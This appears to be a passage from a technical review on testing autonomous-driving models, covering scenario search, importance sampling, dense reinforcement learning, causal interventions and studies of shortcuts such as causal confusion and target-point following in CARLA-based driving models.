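To create contradictory lights, the tester has to override the program that prevents two crossing roads from having green lights at the same time. A driver usually sees only the light for their own road, so the contradiction may become visible only when another car enters the junction. The scene then mostly tests whether the model yields to a crossing car despite a green light. If a police officer signals "stop" beneath a green light, the camera can see both conflicting signals.

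A working light can also look faulty to a camera, because many LED signals flicker, though too fast for people to notice. The CARLA code gives a daytime exposure of about 0.1 milliseconds for a camera on an automated car, which is short enough to fall between flashes of the lamp. A simulator that draws the lamp as steadily lit will not reproduce this effect.

**Brake lamps.** Simulated brake lamps normally come on when a car brakes, so the tester has to control the lamps and the braking separately. There are then four possible scenes: the car ahead brakes with its lamps lit, brakes with them dark, keeps its speed with them lit, or keeps its speed with them dark. If the tester runs only the two scenes in which the car brakes, a model that brakes whenever it gets close to another vehicle could appear to handle both correctly.

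**Sensor data.** Testers can corrupt sensor data after rendering, so the same edits also work on road logs. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (2025) replaces images with black frames to represent a failed camera. Its "Saturate" test changes how vivid the colours are and does not simulate the sensor saturation that glare causes. *Lost in Fog* adds random noise, from a level typical of an ordinary camera chip to one that represents severe amplification in low light.

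A frozen camera that keeps sending its last good image may be harder to detect than one that sends black images, because each image looks normal. Delayed images are also dangerous. At 20 metres per second, a delay of 0.2 seconds makes a stationary obstacle appear 4 metres further away than it is. A tester can check whether the model uses the car's speed signal, which still arrives on time, to detect such faults.

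### Choosing which versions to run

A cut-in scenario with five parameters and ten values for each has 100,000 versions. Random sampling tests only some of them. If the tester draws parameter values as often as they occur in traffic, the share of failed runs estimates the failure rate on the road, but nearly all the runs will be uneventful. Drawing every version with equal probability usually produces more failures, but the share of failed runs no longer estimates the failure rate on the road.

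Evolutionary search uses the results of each run to choose the next. It might start with 50 random scenarios and score each by how close the cars came to colliding. The program keeps the most dangerous scenarios, mixes the parameters of pairs of them, makes small random changes and runs the new set. This works well if near misses lead gradually to crashes. It can fail with a camera fault that appears abruptly, such as a detector that finds a pedestrian at one sun angle and misses them when the angle changes by one degree. It also tends to produce many variants of the same crash, so testers often give higher scores to scenarios that differ from those already found. The number of crashes found depends on the search, so it is a poor way to compare two models. Some searches save time by trying scenarios in a simple simulator first, then repeating the promising ones in a more detailed simulator.

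Whether to search combinations of features depends partly on how much more damage they do than single features. In a small experiment with pairs of LanEvil++ features, Zhang and colleagues found that the lane detector GANet lost an average of 7.5 points of accuracy with one feature and 8.9 with two. Testing one feature at a time would have revealed most of the damage for that detector, though two faults could interact more strongly in other cases.

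A learned adversary, such as Feng and colleagues' network, searches during training and can then respond to the actions of the system under test. Like evolutionary search, it finds failures but does not measure how often they would occur on the road.

### Turning staged failures into a failure rate

Importance sampling lets a tester make dangerous scenes common and still estimate how often they would cause failures in traffic. Let p(x) be the probability of a scenario x on the road and q(x) its probability in the test. After n runs drawn from q, the estimate is

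failure rate ≈ (1/n) Σ F(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

where F is 1 if the run fails and 0 if it does not. The ratio p/q is the run's weight, which reduces the contribution of scenarios that the test made more common.

Suppose a pedestrian steps out in low sun with a probability of one in a million, and the tester raises it to 0.1. Each run with this event is then weighted by 0.000001/0.1, or 0.00001. If 20 of 1,000 runs fail, all of them during the event, the estimated failure rate is 20 × 0.00001/1,000, or 2 in 10 million. The same answer follows from the event occurring in about 100 of the runs and the model failing in a fifth of those, since a fifth of one in a million is 2 in 10 million. With 20 failures, the 95% margin of error is about 43% of the estimate. Ordinary random sampling would need around 100 million runs to produce 20 failures.

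The other 900 runs each have a weight of about 1.1, because the test made ordinary driving slightly less common. If one of them failed, the estimate would rise more than 5,000-fold, to about 1 in 900. A thousand runs can therefore measure failures during the chosen event but provide very little information about rare failures elsewhere.

The method gives a wrong estimate if q misses a region where the model fails. Suppose the simulated pedestrians always come from the right, but the model fails more often when they come from the left. More runs would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't correct the error caused by leaving out pedestrians from the left. To avoid this, Feng and colleagues require q to be above zero for every scenario that can occur on the road and cause a crash.

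A test that only barely meets the condition is not much better. Suppose a scenario that always causes a failure has a road probability of one in 10 million, but the test includes it only once in 100 million runs. Almost every batch of 1,000 runs would miss it and give an estimate that is too low. About one batch in 100,000 would include it, and the weight of 10 would raise that batch's estimate to 1%. The estimate is right on average over all possible batches, but a tester normally has only one batch.

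An error in p changes the estimate in the same proportion. Errors compound when a scenario has many steps, because its weight is the product of p/q over all of them. If the traffic model overstates the probability of each of 20 unusual steps by 10%, the final weight is 6.7 times too high.

### Dense reinforcement learning

Feng and colleagues use a neural network to choose q. Two traffic data sets from the University of Michigan provide a model of ordinary driving, which gives the probability of each possible manoeuvre at each moment. The simulator then repeats the following steps:

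1. A program estimates how likely a crash is within a short time, such as the next second, erring on the high side.
2. If the moment is not critical, every vehicle follows the model of ordinary driving.
3. If it is critical, the program picks the most dangerous nearby car and a hostile manoeuvre for it. The network sets the probability that the car carries out the manoeuvre.
4. The simulator records p/q for each choice and multiplies the ratios together to get the weight of the run.

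The network trains only on the critical moments, joined together with the steps between them removed. This applies Liu and Feng's argument that ordinary driving adds noise to training. In the experiment with eight hostile cars, the method removed 99.3% of the time steps. The network then learned to cause crashes, while the same algorithm trained on all the data made no progress.

The network may stop selecting a manoeuvre that would have caused a crash, and so miss the crash. When Feng and colleagues collected training data using the network's current choices, the resulting test underestimated the crash rate. They avoided this by collecting data with a fixed rule that selected the hostile manoeuvre 1% of the time.

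The paper claims that this makes testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster, measured by the number of tests needed to estimate a crash rate to within about 30%.

| Setting | Ordinary tests | Tests with dense learning | Speed-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
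| Simulated German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

In the last two rows, a real Lincoln drove around an empty track and interacted with virtual traffic. The figures for ordinary tests in those rows, such as the 25 million laps, were calculated, not measured by driving. Feng and colleagues also simplified the traffic model for the track, because the detailed one would still have required around 10,000 laps. A speed-up of about 1,000 to 2,400 times is therefore the better guide to what the method achieves with realistic traffic. None of these figures includes the computation needed to train the network, which ran on 500 processor cores. However, the same trained environment gave an accurate estimate about 1,000 times faster for a second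 driving model without retraining.

On the two-lane highway, cars crashed in about 1 in 300 of the accelerated tests. After weighting, this matched the rate in ordinary simulated traffic of 1.58 crashes per 10 million tests. Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, meaning that they agree on average with the traffic model. If the model has the wrong rate of dangerous cut-ins, the accelerated test reproduces the error.

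The experiments varied the road layout and the movements of other vehicles. The simulated tests used SUMO, a traffic-flow simulator that provides positions and speeds but no camera images, so they provide no evidence about glare or broken lamps. Feng and colleagues suggest that their method could include weather, given enough data on it.

*Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) later extended this idea, using dense reinforcement learning to create adaptive test environments. Feng's group has also moved from measuring safety to improving it in *Breaking through safety performance stagnation in autonomous vehicles with dense learning* (Nature Communications, 2026). *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving* (2026) cites that paper.

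### Removing impossible and unavoidable crashes

A search that rewards crashes will exploit mistakes in the simulator. A car may appear inside another, brake harder than its tyres allow or drive through a barrier. Testers can reject such scenes automatically by checking for overlapping objects and setting limits on acceleration and steering. Subtler problems can pass these checks. Feng and colleagues, for example, assumed that other cars complete a lane change in one second, which is faster than most drivers manage and leaves the car under test less time to respond.

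Some crashes are physically possible but no driver could prevent them. Testers can identify the simplest cases with the braking formula. A cut-in that requires braking at 16.7 metres per second squared is a poor test of a model's judgement, because no car with ordinary tyres could stop in time. Where steering could help, the tester can give a planner full knowledge of the scene and let it search for a safe path. If it finds one, the crash was avoidable in principle, though perhaps only by a driver who knew what would happen. A more realistic standard is whether a simulated careful driver could avoid the crash with a normal reaction time and only the information available from the car.

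The filter for unavoidable crashes can exclude too many cases if it starts at the moment of danger. Suppose a child runs out from between parked cars 12 metres ahead. With a reaction time of half a second and braking of 8 metres per second squared, a car at 50 kilometres per hour needs 19 metres to stop, so the crash looks unavoidable. At 30 kilometres per hour, the car needs only 8.5 metres. If a careful driver would have slowed down beside the parked cars, the model's mistake came several seconds before the child appeared, and the filter should cover those seconds too.

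The tester should apply this filter when looking for faults in the model but not when estimating its crash rate. Real cars also have crashes they could not have prevented, so removing them would make the estimated rate too low. Importance sampling already gives a tiny weight to manoeuvres that people almost never perform, provided the traffic model has their probabilities right. Unavoidable crashes can also reveal differences between models, since one that brakes immediately will hit the obstacle at a lower speed than one that never reacts.

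## How a controlled scene separates a cause from a correlate

When a model fails in a staged scene, the tester knows that something in the scene led to the failure, but not what. To find out, the tester has to change one thing and see whether the output changes.

### Setting a value and observing it

Let Y be a model's output, such as its brake command, and X a feature of the scene, such as glare. A road log gives E[Y | X = x], the average output at the moments when X happened to equal x. A simulator can also give E[Y | do(X = x)], the average output when the tester sets X to x in every scene. The "do" notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. *Epidemiology, genetic epidemiology and Mendelian randomisation* illustrates the difference with stained fingers, which predict lung cancer because they are a sign of smoking, but cleaning them would not change anyone's risk.

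In the earlier example of glare and heavy traffic, the failure rate in the log was 1.8% with glare and 1.3% without. If 40% of all encounters happen in heavy traffic, a tester who switches glare on and off without changing the traffic will measure a failure rate of 1.4% both with and without glare.

A log can sometimes give the same answer. If R is the only confounder, then

E[Y | do(X = x)] = Σᵣ E[Y | X = x, R = r] × P(R = r)

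The tester computes the average output for each value of R, then weights these averages by how common each value is overall. *Causality-driven Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Giamattei, Guerriero and colleagues, 2024) uses this formula to estimate how a car's target speed affects its distance from the centre of the lane when road type influences both. Like the earlier correction for traffic, it works only if the log records road type and covers every relevant combination of road type and target speed.

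### Matched pairs

With matched pairs, the tester renders each scene i with the feature and without it, and subtracts one output from the other:

dᵢ = Yᵢ(with) − Yᵢ(without)

The estimated effect is the average of dᵢ over all pairs. Pairing makes the estimate more precise because differences between streets cancel out. Suppose brake commands have a standard deviation of 0.20 across streets, and the differences within pairs have a standard deviation of 0.05. With 100 pairs, the standard error of the effect is 0.005. Comparing 100 scenes that have the feature with 100 unrelated scenes that lack it would give a standard error of 0.028.

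Opposite effects can cancel out in an average. If a billboard makes a model brake harder on half the streets and more gently on the other half, the average effect may be zero even though the billboard affects the model's braking on every street. The tester should also look at the difference in each scene, including its sign. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) points out that a drop in a driving score does not show whether the model became more or less cautious.

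Each scene in a pair still needs several runs, because a fixed seed may not remove the variation between runs. *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (Foster, Hierons and colleagues, 2025) reports that pedestrians in CARLA move at random even with a fixed seed.

Holding everything else fixed is difficult. CARLA lets testers delete a single object, and *Attention Is Not Relevance* (2026) deletes each object in turn to measure how much it affects the driving. But deleting a parked van also removes its shadow and reveals whatever was behind it. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) handles these side effects with a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. When it changes one road user, it also lets everything that road user affects, directly or indirectly, change and keeps the rest fixed. It makes some changes in the present and others 1.5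 seconds earlier, so that the effects of the earlier changes have time to develop.

### A worked example with brake lights

When the car ahead brakes, its brake lights usually come on and it gets closer, so a model could respond to either. A factorial design tests every combination of the two. These brake commands are invented, with 0 for no braking and 1 for full braking.

| | Gap closing | Gap not closing | Effect of the gap |
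| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brake lights on | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Brake lights off | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Effect of the lights | 0.50 | 0.55 | |

The lights raise the command by 0.50 when the gap is closing and by 0.55 when it is not, so their average effect is 0.525. The average effect of the closing gap is only 0.225. The lights have slightly less effect when the gap is closing, which statisticians call an interaction. With L = 1 for lights on and G = 1 for a closing gap, this formula reproduces all four numbers:

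brake command = 0.05 + 0.55L + 0.25G − 0.05LG

This model would brake too little behind a car with a broken brake lamp. If full braking slows the car by 8 metres per second squared and deceleration is proportional to the braking command, a command of 0.30 gives 2.4 and a command of 0.80 gives 6.4. When closing at 10 metres per second on a car that holds its speed, the model would need a gap of 21 metres to match that speed if the lamps were dark and 8 metres if they were lit. It would also brake at 0.60 when the driver ahead was only resting a foot on the pedal, which could surprise the driver behind.

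### Why the log cannot show this

Suppose a log contains only frames where the lights are on and the gap is closing, and frames where the lights are off and the gap is steady. The example model brakes at 0.80 in the first kind and 0.05 in the second. A model that responded only to the lights, or only to the gap, would do the same.

| Model | Average effect of lights | Average effect of gap | Both present | Neither present | Broken lamp, gap closing |
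| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lights only | 0.75 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Gap only | 0 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| The example | 0.525 | 0.225 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.30 |

All three models would fit even a billion frames of these two kinds equally well, because the log shows that the two effects add up to 0.75 but not how much each contributes.

Real logs have some exceptions, such as a car catching up with a slow lorry whose brake lights are off. Suppose the gap is closing in half of all frames, and the lights are on in 90% of those frames and 10% of the others. The average command is then 0.78 with the lights on and 0.075 with them off. The difference of 0.705 overstates the effect of the lights by about a third, because some of it comes from the gap. Weighting the four combinations with the earlier formula gives the correct 0.525 if the exceptional frames otherwise resemble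 the rest. They probably differ, because cars tend to approach slow lorries gradually and on open roads, and either of those could change the braking.

### Adding more factors

The alternative to a factorial design is to start from one baseline scene and change one factor at a time. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) compares the two approaches in an example with 96 factorial runs. Both identified the same two important factors, but the factorial design gave confidence intervals about 33% narrower with slightly fewer runs, and also estimated interactions. The factorial design is more efficient because every run contributes to the estimate of every effect, as the textbook chapter *Factorial Designs at Two Levels* explains.

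Each two-valued factor doubles the number of combinations, so ten factors need 1,024 scenes. A fractional factorial design runs only some of these, but then some effects can't be told apart. A tester could add rain to the brake-light example without adding runs by making it rain only in the scenes where the lights and the closing gap are both present or both absent. If rain has no effect on the model, the two wet scenes average 0.425 and the two dry ones 0.45. Rain would appear to reduce braking by 0.025, although the whole difference comes from the interaction between lights and gap.

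### An audit that measures variance

Sarkar (2026), in *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failures*, turns this kind of design into an audit of image-recognition models. A generator produces images in which factors such as lighting and background vary independently. The audit then records the model's loss, a measure of its error, on each image and calculates for each factor

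F = variation in loss between the factor's levels / variation within each level

An F of about 1 means that the factor explains no more than chance would. Sarkar divides the problems into two classes. A Type I gap is a failure of coverage, in which the model does badly on values that were scarce or absent in training. A Type II gap is a dependence on a factor that should not matter. A factor that qualifies as both counts as Type I in the audit.

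Sarkar suggests that eight images could test five factors without confusing their effects. That is true only if the factors don't interact, since separating the five main effects from all two-factor interactions takes 16 images. The audits used 5,000 and 400 images, so they don't test whether eight are enough.

In the first experiment, a network learned to recognise three simple shapes from 30,000 images. Sarkar gave each shape its own range of horizontal positions and included only a few of the 40 orientations. Horizontal position predicted the shape perfectly in training, but the audit gave it an F of only 2.1, compared with 45.9 for orientation. The value is probably low because the audit tests each factor separately. At any position, a network that predicts the shape from its position will be right about one shape and wrong about the other two, so its average loss hardly changes with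 position. The shortcut is an interaction between shape and position, and Sarkar acknowledges that the audit measures only main effects. Size had a higher F than position, at 5.8, which makes it a Type II gap by Sarkar's rule, but the published table does not label it as one.

Training on new images aimed at the two planted faults raised accuracy from 49.9% to 79.0%. Training on the same number of images drawn at random from all combinations raised it to 82.4%, so the audit explained the failure but did not lead to the best training data.

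The second experiment trained a network to label every pixel in computer-generated scenes with three objects. The training set held the background, lighting, camera angle and occlusion fixed. To correct the faults, Sarkar added targeted scenes and a penalty that trained the network to respond identically to both images in a matched pair. The penalty covered the background and the direction of the light.

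| Factor | F before | F after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Background complexity | 89.8 | 9.8 |
| Light direction | 5.8 | 1.8 |
| Light intensity | 10.3 | 97.6 |
| Camera angle | 2.2 | 134.5 |

Sarkar calls the rise in the last two rows sensitivity transfer and suggests that the network reused the capacity from one shortcut for another. A developer who repairs one fault should therefore repeat the whole audit. But F is a ratio, and the network made almost no errors after the correction, which raised its average overlap with the correct labels from 0.948 to 0.998. Camera angle may explain most of the few remaining errors without causing more errors than before. Sarkar also published no audit of the network trained without the penalty, so the new scenes could have caused some of the change.

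In a third experiment, the generator was deliberately flawed so that changing the drawing style also changed the object's size by up to 30%. The F for style rose from 2.4 to 7.1, while the F for size fell from 11.4 to 3.6. A driving simulator that changed the size of cars when the tester changed their paint would mislead the tester in the same way. None of the three experiments used road scenes or photographs.

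### Causal testing with hidden and interacting variables

Running every combination in CARLA takes a long time; the scenarios in Foster and colleagues' study took 13 minutes each on average. Causal testing reuses existing runs, even if nobody designed them as an experiment. The tester draws a causal graph, in which a missing arrow is a claim that one variable has no direct effect on another. Software then uses the graph to identify which confounders to adjust for, and a regression estimates the effect. The runs must include every value the tester wants to compare, a requirement called positivity.

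Foster and colleagues applied the method to two trained driving agents and two "privileged" agents that received the true positions of other road users. One test checked whether CARLA's public benchmark applied the right penalties for infractions. The benchmark multiplies the penalty by the share of the route completed and by the share driven inside the lane, so these variables interact. With the interaction in the regression, every penalty they could test was correct. Without it, a tester would have wrongly reported two penalties as faulty, because the estimated penalty factor for hitting a vehicle was 0.48 instead of 0.60 for one of the trained agents, and the factor for hitting a fixed object was 0.54 instead of 0.65.

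Another test replaced the simulated Lincoln with a BMW Isetta, a tiny car from the 1950s. The infraction score fell by about 0.11 for both trained agents, which had trained only in the Lincoln. The score runs from 1 for no infraction down to 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian. An analysis of half the data, with no route driven in both cars, led to the same conclusions. The cars differ in both size and handling, so the test shows that changing the car affected the trained agents' scores but can't separate the effects of those two differences. One privileged agent did slightly better in the BMW. Some scenarios started the car in a position that already counted as an infraction, and this happened less often to the smaller car.

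The third test measured the simulator's speed. The logs did not record how many pedestrians and vehicles were present, and both can affect how long a route lasts and how much computing each simulated second takes. Foster and colleagues worked around the missing counts by using route length as an instrument, a variable that affects the outcome only through the suspected cause. If an extra kilometre adds 100 simulated seconds and 450 seconds of computing, each simulated second takes 4.5 seconds to compute. The newer version of CARLA was slower for all four agents by this estimate.

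They then recovered the missing numbers to check their conclusion, which held for three of the four. Ignoring the hidden variables would have given more accurate estimates, with a median error of 0.001, compared with 0.31 for the instrument. The confounding here was too weak to show that the instrument was worth using, but a tester without the missing numbers could not have known that.

### Learning the causal graph to choose tests

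Drawing the graph takes expert knowledge, which Foster and colleagues consider the main barrier to causal testing. CART, the method that Giamattei and colleagues developed, learns the graph from earlier tests instead. It repeats four steps:

1. An algorithm infers from the results so far which inputs affect which outputs.
2. CART picks an input, such as the weather, and estimates E[Y | do(X = x)] for each possible value without running the simulator.
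3. It runs the version that it predicts will come closest to breaking the safety requirements.
4. It adds the result to the data and updates the graph.

Giamattei and colleagues used CART to test Pylot, an automated driving system, in CARLA, with 16 inputs and six requirements. Starting from 100 random tests, CART found an average of 13.65 violations in two hours. SAMOTA, an existing method that predicts results with ordinary machine learning, found between 8.80 and 9.45 depending on its starting data, and random testing found 5.25. When CART started with only 39 tests, it found 10.95, which was not significantly more than SAMOTA. All the violations CART found were of a few requirements, mostly keeping a safe distance from other vehicles and reaching the destination in time, and none involved pedestrians.

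It is less clear that causal reasoning produced the improvement. The 100 starting tests used random inputs, so there was little confounding to remove. CART also combined the six requirements into a single score, while the methods it was compared with did not. A fairer test would run the same search with a non-causal prediction model.

Learning a graph from data also requires assumptions. One is that the data include every common cause of the variables in the graph. Another, called faithfulness, is that causal effects don't cancel out and make linked variables look unrelated. If a tester can set the inputs freely, checking an important arrow with matched pairs is safer than relying on the algorithm.

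### Deciding which dependences are legitimate

An intervention shows what a model depends on, but not whether it should. Brake lights are a good early warning, so the model in the example should use them without giving too little weight to the closing gap.

The standard for what counts as a cause has to come from outside the experiment. *Beyond the Leaderboard* classifies pedestrians as a cause and lighting as a nuisance in advance, while *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) uses accident videos with the causal factors marked. In *CADET*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) try to automate the decision with physics. Their audit works on driving models that keep an internal list of detected road users. It deletes one entry at a time, reruns the planner and measures how far the planned path moves. Dividing each shift in the path by the largest one for that scene gives an influence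 I between 0 and 1.

The audit then estimates how plausible it is that the road user could affect the car:

ρ = c × max(π, τ) × ω

Here c is the model's confidence in the detection, and π is how much the road user's position or predicted movement overlaps the car's path. The urgency τ rises as the time to a collision gets shorter, and is zero if no collision is coming. The weight ω is higher for vulnerable road users such as pedestrians. The score is I × (1 − ρ), which leaves out a term that the single-frame audit could not use. The audit flags a dependence as spurious if the score exceeds 0.5 and ρ is below 0.6.

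Guo and colleagues tested the audit against known answers by programming a simple planner to brake for real hazards, but also for mailboxes and, in sunny weather, for billboards. They then compared ways of finding these shortcuts in 400 artificial scenes. Precision is the share of flagged dependences that were spurious, and recall is the share of spurious dependences that the method flagged.

| What the method uses | Precision | Recall |
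| --- | --- | --- |
| Influence only | 0.34 | 0.92 |
| Physics only | 0.19 | 0.91 |
| Change in influence between environments | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Influence and physics together | 0.95 | 0.89 |

Influence alone did badly because the planner also responded strongly to real hazards. The combined result is impressive, but the scenes suited the rule because the shortcuts were almost always objects beside the road, which the physics formula treats as irrelevant.

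Guo and colleagues audited SparseDrive, an end-to-end model, on 81 frames of real driving. Road users that the formula classed as relevant had, on average, about nine times as much influence as those it classed as irrelevant. But in a typical frame, the most influential irrelevant road user moved the plan as much as an average relevant one. This compares a maximum with an average, and with about 50 detections per frame, the largest of many small effects could be sizeable by chance. When they removed everything the audit had flagged, the plan's average distance from the human driver's path grew from 0.89 to 0.96 metres. They treat this as almost no change, but it could also mean that some of the flagged road users mattered.

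The formula assumes that the model's perception is correct, as Guo and colleagues acknowledge. Because ρ includes the detection confidence, a pedestrian the model detects with low confidence in glare can look irrelevant. With a confidence of 0.4 and a weight of 1, ρ cannot exceed 0.4 even if a collision is imminent. If that pedestrian has the most influence on the plan, the score is at least 0.6 and the audit flags the model's response as spurious. A higher weight for pedestrians reduces this risk.

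The formula also assumes that current movement is a good guide to what matters. A child standing still on the kerb, three metres to the side, is outside the two-metre limit that Guo and colleagues set on each side of the car's path. Both π and τ are then zero, so the audit could flag a model for slowing down, even though a careful driver would do the same. It could also flag a model for slowing beside parked cars that might hide a child.

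Finally, the audit assesses whole road users, not their individual features. In the brake-light example, the car ahead is in the path and getting closer, so ρ is high if the detection is confident, and the audit would never flag the car. To find that the model relies too much on the lamps, the tester would still need the four scenes, controlling the lamps and the gap separately.

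## What interventions have shown about driving models

Researchers have used interventions to find several shortcuts in driving models. Some edited the inputs of a trained model while keeping its weights fixed. Others trained the same network twice, with and without a certain input. Training twice shows which shortcuts a training method tends to produce, but a tester has to probe a particular model to learn what it relies on.

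### Extra information that makes driving worse

Many driving models learn by behavioural cloning, which trains a network to reproduce what an expert driver did in each recorded situation. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a camera image that includes the dashboard, where an indicator lights up whenever the driver brakes. A network can predict braking from the indicator almost perfectly. On the road, the indicator lights up only after the network has braked, so a network that relies on it will not brake for a pedestrian. This failure is known as causal confusion. The network drives better when the dashboard is covered, even though it then has less information.

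The experiments used two simple control tasks and three Atari games, and the dashboard is only an illustration. Networks of the same design learned from the same demonstrations, either with or without the expert's previous action added to their input. In the games, this action appeared as a small number on the screen. All the networks predicted the expert's actions with almost no error in demonstrations not used in training. When they had to act for themselves, the networks given the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to do as well as the others or never caught up. In Pong, they predicted the expert's actions better than the other networks but played worse.

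For driving, de Haan and colleagues reproduce results from another team's simulated test in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A network that received the car's past positions predicted recorded driving better than one that did not, with an error of 0.83 against 0.99. But it drove worse in the simulation, averaging 6.5 collisions against the other network's 3.4 and needing 2.9 interventions against 1.3. The spread between runs was nearly as large as these averages, so the driving result is weaker evidence than the results from the other games.

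Ordinary test data can't reveal this problem because the expert chose every action in the data, so the previous action still predicts the next one well. When the network drives, the previous actions are its own rather than the expert's.

### Cars that stay stopped

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls a model's reliance on the previous action the "copycat problem". Codevilla, López and colleagues had already found a related fault in CARLA in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019). Like the network in the earlier red-light example, their models used low speed as a cue not to accelerate, and some never moved again after stopping. Codevilla and colleagues called this the inertia problem and counted an episode as an instance if the car had not used the throttle for at least eight seconds when time ran out.

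The share of these episodes rose with the amount of training data. The published timeout figures include these episodes and show where the effect was largest. The figures are for driving in a town without traffic, averaged over three runs.

| Test conditions | Success, 10 hours of training data | Success, 100 hours | Timeouts, 10 hours | Timeouts, 100 hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar town and weather | 97% | 96% | 1% | 2% |
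| New town, familiar weather | 66% | 72% | 13% | 8% |
| New town and new weather | 91% | 55% | 4% | 42% |

More data made performance much worse when both the town and the weather were new, but slightly reduced timeouts when only the town was new. All the training data came from one town, so the extra 90 hours added many more frames of waiting cars but no new streets.

The models in the table already included a partial remedy. Codevilla and colleagues had trained them to estimate the car's speed from the camera image as well as to drive, which encouraged them to detect visual cues such as traffic lights and free road. With 10 hours of data, the model succeeded in 91% of episodes in the empty new town with new weather, compared with 66% for a version without speed estimation. In regular traffic, speed estimation raised the success rate only from 54% to 57%, and some cars still got stuck even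 with it.

In one comparison, two models differed only in the random seed used for training. One ran into other vehicles more often, while the other tended to stop when there was no hazard. A tester who finds a shortcut in one trained model should therefore repeat the probe after retraining, even if the design and data are the same.

### Steering towards the target point

In many CARLA tests, the model receives its route as a series of target points, which are map positions in the centre of the lane about 30 metres apart. Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger asked in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (2023) why models trained only on recorded driving recovered so well from steering errors. They trained one version of the TransFuser model with target points and another with commands such as "turn right", which don't indicate where the lane is. On 16 routes in two unfamiliar towns, the version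 with target points completed 84% of the route on average, and the version with commands completed 56%. The version with target points never strayed far from its route, while the version with commands did so 0.86 times per kilometre.

In an experiment to find out how target points helped, the car was forced out of its lane. Its planned path then bent towards the nearest target point. If the point was close, this brought the car back to the middle of the lane. If the point lay beyond a bend, the car cut the corner, and in the published examples it drove into the opposing lane. A model can legitimately use a target point to decide where to go, but not to infer where the road runs along the way.

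The shortcut partly depended on the network's design. TransFuser averaged its bird's-eye view of the scene into a single summary before planning, which discarded most of the information about where things were. When Jaeger and colleagues replaced the averaging with a component that preserved positions, collisions with fixed objects fell from 1.04 to 0.55 per kilometre, and to 0.10 when the training data also included views from shifted and rotated cameras.

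Both problems are still current. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026), released in November, names copying the current speed and following target points as the two shortcuts that its training method is meant to prevent. According to the laboratory, a model that copies its speed brakes too late when the car ahead slows down. Its method has three stages:

1. The network first learns to find roads and objects in camera images, without receiving the car's speed or any target points.
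2. It then learns to drive with the speed but still without target points.
3. Finally it receives up to three target points, while the part that processes images stays fixed. Training hides each point 91% of the time, so about 75% of the examples contain none (0.91³).

KE:SAI reports that, for the same amount of computing, adding target points late in training works better than supplying them from the start, and that a single model trained this way matches the best comparable models on six benchmarks. These are the laboratory's own results, and a good benchmark score doesn't establish that the model no longer relies on a shortcut. A tester could check by giving the finished model a false speed, or by moving a target point off the road, while leaving the images unchanged.

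### Switching inputs off and editing them

Li, Li and colleagues (2024) ran this kind of test in CARLA for *Exploring the Causality of End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. Their model combined camera and lidar data into a bird's-eye view. It also received other inputs, such as the colour of the traffic light, directly from the simulator, so these were always correct. They set one input at a time to zero and measured the driving score, which was 95.3 with all inputs intact.

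| Input set to zero | Driving score | Share of route completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detailed route | 20.6 | 29% |
| Target point | 32.6 | 47% |
| Traffic lights | 49.7 | 82% |
| Bird's-eye view from the sensors | 51.7 | 81% |
| Current speed | 88.6 | 93% |
| Earlier speeds | 93.9 | 100% |
| List of obstacles | 94.9 | 98% |
| Command such as "turn right" | 96.6 | 99% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the obstacle list, the commands, the map and the stop signs are insignificant for planning. This conclusion is too strong, at least for obstacles, because the bird's-eye view also contains them. The model could lose either source and still avoid a collision. To find out whether obstacles matter, a tester would have to remove them from both the list and the bird's-eye view.

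Editing an input gave different information from deleting it. When Li and colleagues changed only the route or only the target point, the car largely kept to its original path. When they changed both, it followed the new path even towards the edge of the road or in the wrong direction, and the model therefore relied heavily on navigation.

Li and colleagues also replaced the measured speed with a false one. At a constant 0 metres per second, the car crept forward as if it were just setting off, and at a constant 10 it accelerated noticeably but still avoided obstacles. The speed input affected how fast the car drove without overriding its response to obstacles. The creeping also suggests that the model depended less on speed than Codevilla and colleagues' models, which could stop and never restart. Li and colleagues had randomly hidden inputs during training to prevent shortcuts, but they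 did not report the same test on a model trained without this. They also changed a green light to red in the input list, and the car braked before the stop line. This shows that the planner used the light's colour, but because the colour came from the simulator, it leaves open whether the cameras could have supplied it.

### Replacing the camera with memories

A driving model that receives no camera images performs badly, but the lack of information about the road layout may matter more than the lack of information about traffic. Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026), in *Driving on Memory*, separated the two effects by replacing current images with stored ones from the same place. They saved the encoded views that an end-to-end planner, DrivoR, produced from the training drives, along with the position of each. In a test, the planner received up to ten stored views from within 20 metres of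 the car, plus the car's current speed and acceleration and a route command. The stored views could show a crossing ahead or a street that is usually busy, but not the cars and people there now.

The rows below use different scoring systems, so only the scores within a row are comparable.

| Benchmark | Cameras | No cameras | Memories |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NAVSIM v1: real images, one four-second plan | 93.7 | 72.9 | 91.1 |
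| NAVSIM v2: adds rendered views and reactive traffic | 46.7 | 28.3 | 45.0 |
| Bench2Drive: CARLA, closed loop | 61.0 | 11.6 | 34.7 |
| RealEngine: photorealistic rendering, closed loop | 88.2 | 55.1 | 72.3 |
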